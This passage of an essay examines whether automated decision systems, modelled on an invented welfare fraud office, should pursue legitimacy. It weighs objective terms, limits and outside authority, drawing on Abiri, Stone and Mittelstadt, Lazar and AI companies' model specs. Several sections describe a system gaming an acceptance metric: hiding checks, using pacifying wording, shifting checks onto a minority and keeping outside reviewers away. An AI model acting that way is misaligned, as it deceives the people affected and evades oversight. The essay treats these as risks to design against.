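The lighter policy does better every year from the fourth on, but its running total does not overtake the heavier policy's until the seventh. An official with a four-year term would therefore look more successful with the heavier checks.

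In the long run, the office makes 10*f* − 5*f*² + 20(1 − 0.2*f*), or 20 + 6*f* − 5*f*², which is highest at *f* = 0.6. Even an office that cared only about money, and not about legitimacy for its own sake, would choose 0.6 if it looked far enough ahead. If it valued each year 10 percent less than the year before, it would choose about 0.72.

The answer depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.05 for the damage checks do to cooperation. If checks did no damage, *f* = 1 would be best over any period, and if they did twice as much, the best long-run choice would be 0.2. The tax studies found no consistent fall in cooperation among people whose audits turned up nothing, so the real figure could be close to zero for some kinds of check. An operator would have to measure the damage before planning around it, perhaps by randomly varying the intensity of checks between districts.

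### What would a separate term add?

Suppose the designers add 10*c* to the long-run objective to represent legitimacy. The best intensity falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and cooperation settles at 92 percent instead of 88. The office makes €21.6 million a year, which is €200,000 less than before. Its accounts already included the value of cooperation, so the new term counts the same benefit twice unless the accounts left something out.

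They may well have done. If people who lose trust in one agency also avoid others, the office bears only part of the harm its checks cause. If cooperation is worth another 10*c* to hospitals and tax offices, then *f* = 0.4 is best for the government as a whole, and the extra term merely makes the office count the losses to other agencies.

A legitimacy term could also help a system that cannot plan ahead. Adding 10*c* to a one-year objective would achieve nothing, because last year's checks have already determined this year's cooperation. The designers would have to subtract the later damage from this year's objective. In this model, losing one unit of *c* does 20 units of damage the next year, 15 the year after and so on, for a total of 80. Checks therefore do 80 × 0.05*f*, or 4*f*, of future damage. A system that maximises 10*f* − 5*f*² − 4*f* will choose *f* = 0.6 without looking beyond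 the current year.

These are practical uses of a legitimacy term in a system's objectives. Someone who thinks legitimacy matters in itself would give it weight even if no agency lost money. Data on cooperation can't settle how large that weight should be.

Cooperation is also a poor measure of legitimacy, because people can cooperate out of fear. Americans who had to pay more tax after an audit later declared far more income, yet in a separate survey, people in that position trusted the tax agency less. A system rewarded for cooperation might learn to get it by frightening people.

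### A term, a limit or an outside authority

Designers could include legitimacy in the objective, set a limit the system may not cross, or leave the decision to an outside institution.

| Design | In the invented office | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the objective | The system adds 10*c* to its score and chooses *f* = 0.4 | A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh lost trust |
| A limit on the result | The system must keep cooperation at 90 percent or more, so it chooses *f* = 0.5 | It has no reason to aim above 90 percent |
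| A limit on conduct | The system may not hide checks from the people it checks | The rule covers only the abuses that designers thought of |
| Authority outside the system | An elected council sets *f* and can stop the checks | The council may decide badly, slowly or without good information |

A term and a limit have different effects if fraud becomes more common and the direct gain from checks doubles. With the 10*c* term, the best intensity rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and cooperation falls to 86 percent. With the 90 percent limit, the intensity stays at 0.5. The limit costs little in the original example, where the office still makes €21.75 million a year, but it would cost more if fraud became common. Whether people's trust should be traded for larger gains is a political question, so someone has to decide who answers it.

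An outside authority can use the other designs as tools. A council could set the limit, choose the weight on cooperation and change both after hearing from claimants. The system would not need its own view of what makes its power legitimate, but it would have to follow the council's decisions, report accurately on what it was doing and not resist correction.

### Abiri's case for a separate aim

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri distinguishes legitimacy from alignment and wants the law to pursue both. On his view, even with the best choice of *f*, claimants could still ask who had the right to value their cooperation at 20 rather than 40.

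His recommendations are for lawmakers and institutions, so they support outside authority much more than a legitimacy term in the system's objective. He proposes three principles. "Integration" means making rules in bodies that people already accept as authoritative, such as legislatures or agencies with public rulemaking. "Familiarity" means publishing rules and reasons in forms people know how to use, with a plain rulebook and a record of changes. "Contestation" means letting people have a decision reviewed within a fixed time by someone impartial who can correct the rule as well as the individual result.

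The power to correct the rule matters most when decisions are locally correct, as were the Dutch demands that parents repay all their childcare benefit. Those demands also show a weakness in the principle of integration, because the rule behind them came from legislators and judges, the recognised authorities on Dutch law.

Abiri acknowledges that the outward forms of law can win acceptance without giving people any power. He cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality raised perceived legitimacy even without rights guarantees or independent courts. This held for online censorship too, though fair treatment had a larger effect. He calls the danger "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules that don't constrain it and holds consultations that give people no influence. An objective based on perceived legitimacy would have a serious problem here, because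 a censor could score well on it.

### Acceptance and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object to treating acceptance as legitimacy. They argue that someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate means that the police have no right to use it, and that she could be correct even if most people disagreed.

They also deny that good performance gives anyone the right to decide. Even if you would manage an impulsive friend's money better than she does, and do it carefully and kindly, you aren't entitled to take over her bank account. Similarly, a company that can predict fraud more accurately than caseworkers hasn't earned the right to decide which errors matter most.

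Stone and Mittelstadt's argument relies on the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how power is used, while legitimacy, in their view, concerns who holds it. An illegitimate government may still be right to do some things, as when apartheid South Africa enforced its law against murder, but a good result does not give it the right to rule.

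Lazar uses "legitimacy" and "authority" differently in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, a handout for a talk. He calls power legitimate when people use it in the right way, and says they have authority when they are the right people to use it. He gives Facebook's Oversight Board as an example of legitimacy without authority. Under either usage, a body can follow excellent procedures and still lack the right to decide.

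Lazar also argues that operators owe explanations mainly to the public, not just to the person affected. An honest claimant may want to know which document would clear her, but citizens need to know who chose the data, which definition of fairness the designers adopted and whether anyone had authorised them to choose it. He asks why the chief executive and engineers behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, should have been the ones to choose a definition of fairness. This is a good question because Chouldechova proved that someone has to choose between definitions.

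Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of a right to decide:

- **Consent** works poorly for important decisions, because people rarely understand the system and often have no alternative to it. A welfare claimant can hardly take her claim to a competitor. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so relying on consent would leave them the most exposed to illegitimate systems.
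- **Public reason**, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires a justification that no reasonable person would reject. It suits basic rights better than details. Reasonable people will disagree about how many honest claimants an office may check to find one incorrect claim.
- **Democratic authorisation** gives citizens equal influence over the decision, so it can work even when they continue to disagree.

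In the journal version of *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) conclude that consent and public reason can justify some systems, but that democratic authorisation applies more widely. They think a new vote is needed when automation gives power to someone new, such as a software supplier, or changes the power an official already had. Not every system needs one, in their view. An employer, for example, already has the right to hire and fire.

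They still think acceptance is worth measuring, because it affects whether people will use a system and because public disapproval can force powerful organisations to change, as campaigns against sweatshop labour did with Nike and Apple. Both they and Abiri reject the idea that an accurate system is automatically legitimate. But they disagree about whether public recognition makes power legitimate or is only a rough sign that it may be. If recognition is only a sign, training a system to maximise it would be a mistake even if the system never deceived anyone.

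### What AI companies' constitutions contain

AI companies now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents apply to general-purpose models, not to the scoring tools that welfare offices have used so far, but they show where designers have put similar concerns. One of the three goals in the opening of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. This resembles the instrumental case for legitimacy, except that the goal is to protect the company.

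OpenAI does not ask its models to pursue that goal directly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the opening goals help resolve ambiguities but are not instructions to the model. Even benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one a model should pursue on its own. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only instructions that seemed good for society, it would be judging morality on everyone's behalf. The same argument counts against letting a model decide for itself whether the public would regard its power as rightful.

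Some related concerns appear as limits in the 2025 document, which rules out using the models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared that document with the version that replaced it in October 2026 and found these red lines unchanged.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Legitimacy is not one of them. Care comes closest, since it includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good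 judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human oversight.

A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what people really want or what a future society should choose. The model may point out consequences that someone has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual opinion as their decision. The new version also tells models to support people's efforts to oversee, correct or shut them down, which is close to what the design with an outside authority would require.

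Decision subjects fit awkwardly into this scheme. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, with its own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then those of the user. If a welfare office built a fraud checker on such a model, the office would be the developer, a caseworker might be the user, and the claimant would be neither. Under the 2025 rules, quoted text has no authority by default, so the model would treat a letter of objection in her file as information, not as instructions. This is sensible because otherwise anyone could write in and order the model to approve a claim. But it means her right to object has to come from the office or the law.

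Critics have raised a similar problem with Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* argues that the document directs the model but doesn't assure users that they will be protected or give them a way to object if protection fails. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and warns against mistaking transparency for legitimacy. Both criticisms concern who holds power, so adding the word "legitimacy" to the constitution would not answer them.

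*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that the public should help write the constitutions used to train AI models, through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then have to train any frontier model operating in the jurisdiction on the result. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment because it assumes that training on written principles works as developers claim. A public constitution would also be general, so it might forbid secret checks on welfare claimants but could hardly settle how many checks a particular office should carry out.

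### Asking the public

Companies and researchers have begun to consult people about how models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several prompts. An AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

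OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It named greater legitimacy as a key goal, but conceded that such a heavily automated process might not provide enough of it. It also did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

The 80 percent figure measures agreement about replies. Participants did not review the Spec, and their rankings cannot show whether they thought OpenAI had the right to write it. Someone could agree with every rule in the Spec and still want an elected body to have final authority over it.

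*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) makes legitimacy one of six criteria for the values used in training, and defines it as recognition and endorsement by the people affected. In the paper's trial, a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three divisive prompts, such as a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot turned the answers into short descriptions of what each person thought mattered, and participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. These judgments formed a network called a moral graph.

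About 89 percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if others did not vote their value the wisest. This is encouraging evidence that people can accept losing an argument, but they had less to lose than a claimant facing a fraud check. They were arguing only about what a chatbot should say, and nobody had to live with a decision based on the graph, because the researchers left training a model on it for later work.

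### When hiding the checks pays

A system that gains from acceptance could improve its score without treating anyone better. Suppose the welfare office starts checking people through bank records they do not know it can see, and this halves the damage to cooperation. The best long-run intensity of checking rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the office hears fewer complaints and makes €23.2 million a year instead of €21.8 million.

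Concealment improves the system's score even without a legitimacy term, because the office benefits from the cooperation it keeps. Adding 10*c* increases that improvement from 1.4 to 1.65. The instrumental argument for legitimacy, taken alone, therefore also supports concealment.

This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if a system tries out different letters and keeps the ones claimants rate most highly. In the German experiment on refusal letters, the phrase "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings although it told people nothing. A system could find many such phrases, along with ways of making people feel heard without changing any decisions. The worry that fair procedures can pacify people with a just complaint becomes more serious when a system is selecting for whatever pacifies them.

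A possible reply is to measure only informed acceptance. Independent researchers could tell a sample of claimants exactly what the system had done, then ask what they thought of it. Any hidden checks would then lower measured acceptance, because the claimants would know about them. However, the operator would need to keep the system from influencing the survey, and claimants who learned of a hidden check might reasonably doubt that they had been told everything.

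Robustness, another of Klingefjord and colleagues' six criteria, offers a partial safeguard. It means that a resourceful outsider should find it hard to influence the values used in training. Their example is someone who bribes the paid workers whose judgments train a model. But a widely used system could also shape the opinions that its designers later collect, which would be another case of performative prediction.

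A limit on conduct deals with concealment more directly. The law could require the office to notify everyone it checks, including people it clears. The office could wait until the check is over to avoid warning fraudsters. The system could not then raise its score by keeping checks secret, and nobody would need to measure opinion to see whether the office had obeyed.

### Majorities and minorities

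A system can raise average acceptance by treating a minority worse. In the invented office with 2,000 claimants in group A and 8,000 in group B, suppose 70 percent of each group accept the system. If the office moves checks from B to A, acceptance might rise to 80 percent in group B and fall to 40 percent in group A. The average would rise to 72 percent, so a system rewarded for average acceptance would be rewarded for the change.

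Surveying the whole public could make this worse, since most voters are not claimants and tend to overestimate how willing claimants are to have AI decide. Consulting only the people affected would avoid that error but not the imbalance between groups A and B.

One remedy is to reward agreement across groups instead of the total number of supporters. Klingefjord and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked members of the public to submit and vote on principles for a model. It favoured statements supported by people who otherwise disagreed. This protects minorities better than a simple count, but it tends to favour vague statements. One of the project's principles was that "the AI should always do the right thing".

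Another remedy is to judge the system by the group that accepts it least. The office would then keep the even spread of checks, because 70 percent acceptance in that group is better than 40. But someone has to define the groups, and designers may miss one, as Amsterdam did when it did not check for bias against applicants with children. Rights are also necessary, because a secret risk model intrudes just as much on the people it scores when every group has grown used to it.

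### Can one group block a fair rule?

Protecting the least satisfied group creates the opposite problem. Landlords who hide rental income may dislike a tax check that treats everyone alike, and users who send threats may reject a rule against threats. If the system has to satisfy every group, people who benefit from breaking a fair rule can block the rule.

Public reason offers a way to sort these objections. A landlord cannot expect others to accept "I would like to keep the money" as a reason for abolishing checks, but an honest member of group A can expect them to take seriously her complaint that she is ten times as likely to face a false flag. Many real objections fall in between, though, and a system that decided which of them were reasonable would be deciding whose consent counted.

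This question can be hard to answer, as it was in Amsterdam, where the city's case for the fraud checker Smart Check and the Participation Council's objection to it were both reasonable. Giving the council a veto would have stopped a system that turned out to work badly, but it would have left the work to caseworkers, whom the council also considered discriminatory.

A right to a reasoned answer is a better compromise than a veto. Abiri suggests that when the public helps to write rules, the institution adopting those rules should have to consider the public's proposals and either accept them or justify its refusal. In Amsterdam, that could have meant putting the council's letter before elected city councillors well before the pilot. The councillors might still have approved the pilot, but claimants would have known who had decided and why, and could have campaigned to vote those councillors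 out.

Even with equal votes, Group A could lose every vote about its own treatment because it makes up only a fifth of the claimants. Democratic authorisation therefore works best for choices within limits that a majority cannot easily remove, such as a cap on how often the office may check someone without finding anything.

### When distrust is deserved

Low trust is sometimes warranted. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public thought well of Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo until their misconduct came to light. More trust in those companies would only have helped the misconduct continue. Rotterdam's fraud algorithm likewise looked worse once outsiders could examine it, so a system rewarded for being trusted would have had an incentive to keep them out.

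Distrust can also reveal mistakes an operator has missed, as news reports did with the British child benefit checks. A system that treated those reports only as damage to its legitimacy might have sent parents reassuring letters. When trust falls, someone outside the system should find out why.

Designers could aim for people to trust a system as much as it deserves, and could measure this with MacCoun's test for over-optimism about appeals. If people believe appeals work better than they do, the office could correct more mistakes or tell people how well appeals actually work.

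Accurate beliefs are not enough, though. If no appeals succeeded and everybody knew it, the gap between belief and reality would be zero, but the system would be terrible. The office would need a separate target for correcting mistakes. Ordinary standards of accuracy and fairness would then make up most of its objective, with trust as a check on whether people can see the results.

### Acceptance or resignation?

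People may also stop objecting because they no longer expect anything to change. Stone and Mittelstadt cite research showing that people become less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of everyday life. Automation can add to this effect because it seems objective and companies often keep the details secret. A system could therefore gain acceptance just by staying in use.

A survey question about fairness may not reveal the difference. Imane, the Rotterdam claimant, complied with officials she feared, so she would count towards *c* in the invented office.

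Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, describes how resignation could spread even if a system made no mistakes. He imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly but has no right to choose the task's purpose. A public agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody she can reach can explain why the rule is the way it is. If this goes on for years, caseworkers lose the habit of giving reasons, and applicants that of asking for them. Appeals would become rarer, and an operator could easily mistake that for satisfaction.

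Independent reviewers could tell satisfaction from resignation by examining decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 claims and receive 50 appeals. Reviewers find 10 mistakes among the 950 unchallenged refusals in the first office and 200 in the second. The offices have the same appeal rate, but in the second, many people with a good case did not appeal. Reviewers could then ask those people whether they thought the refusal was right, did not know they could appeal, or saw no point in trying.
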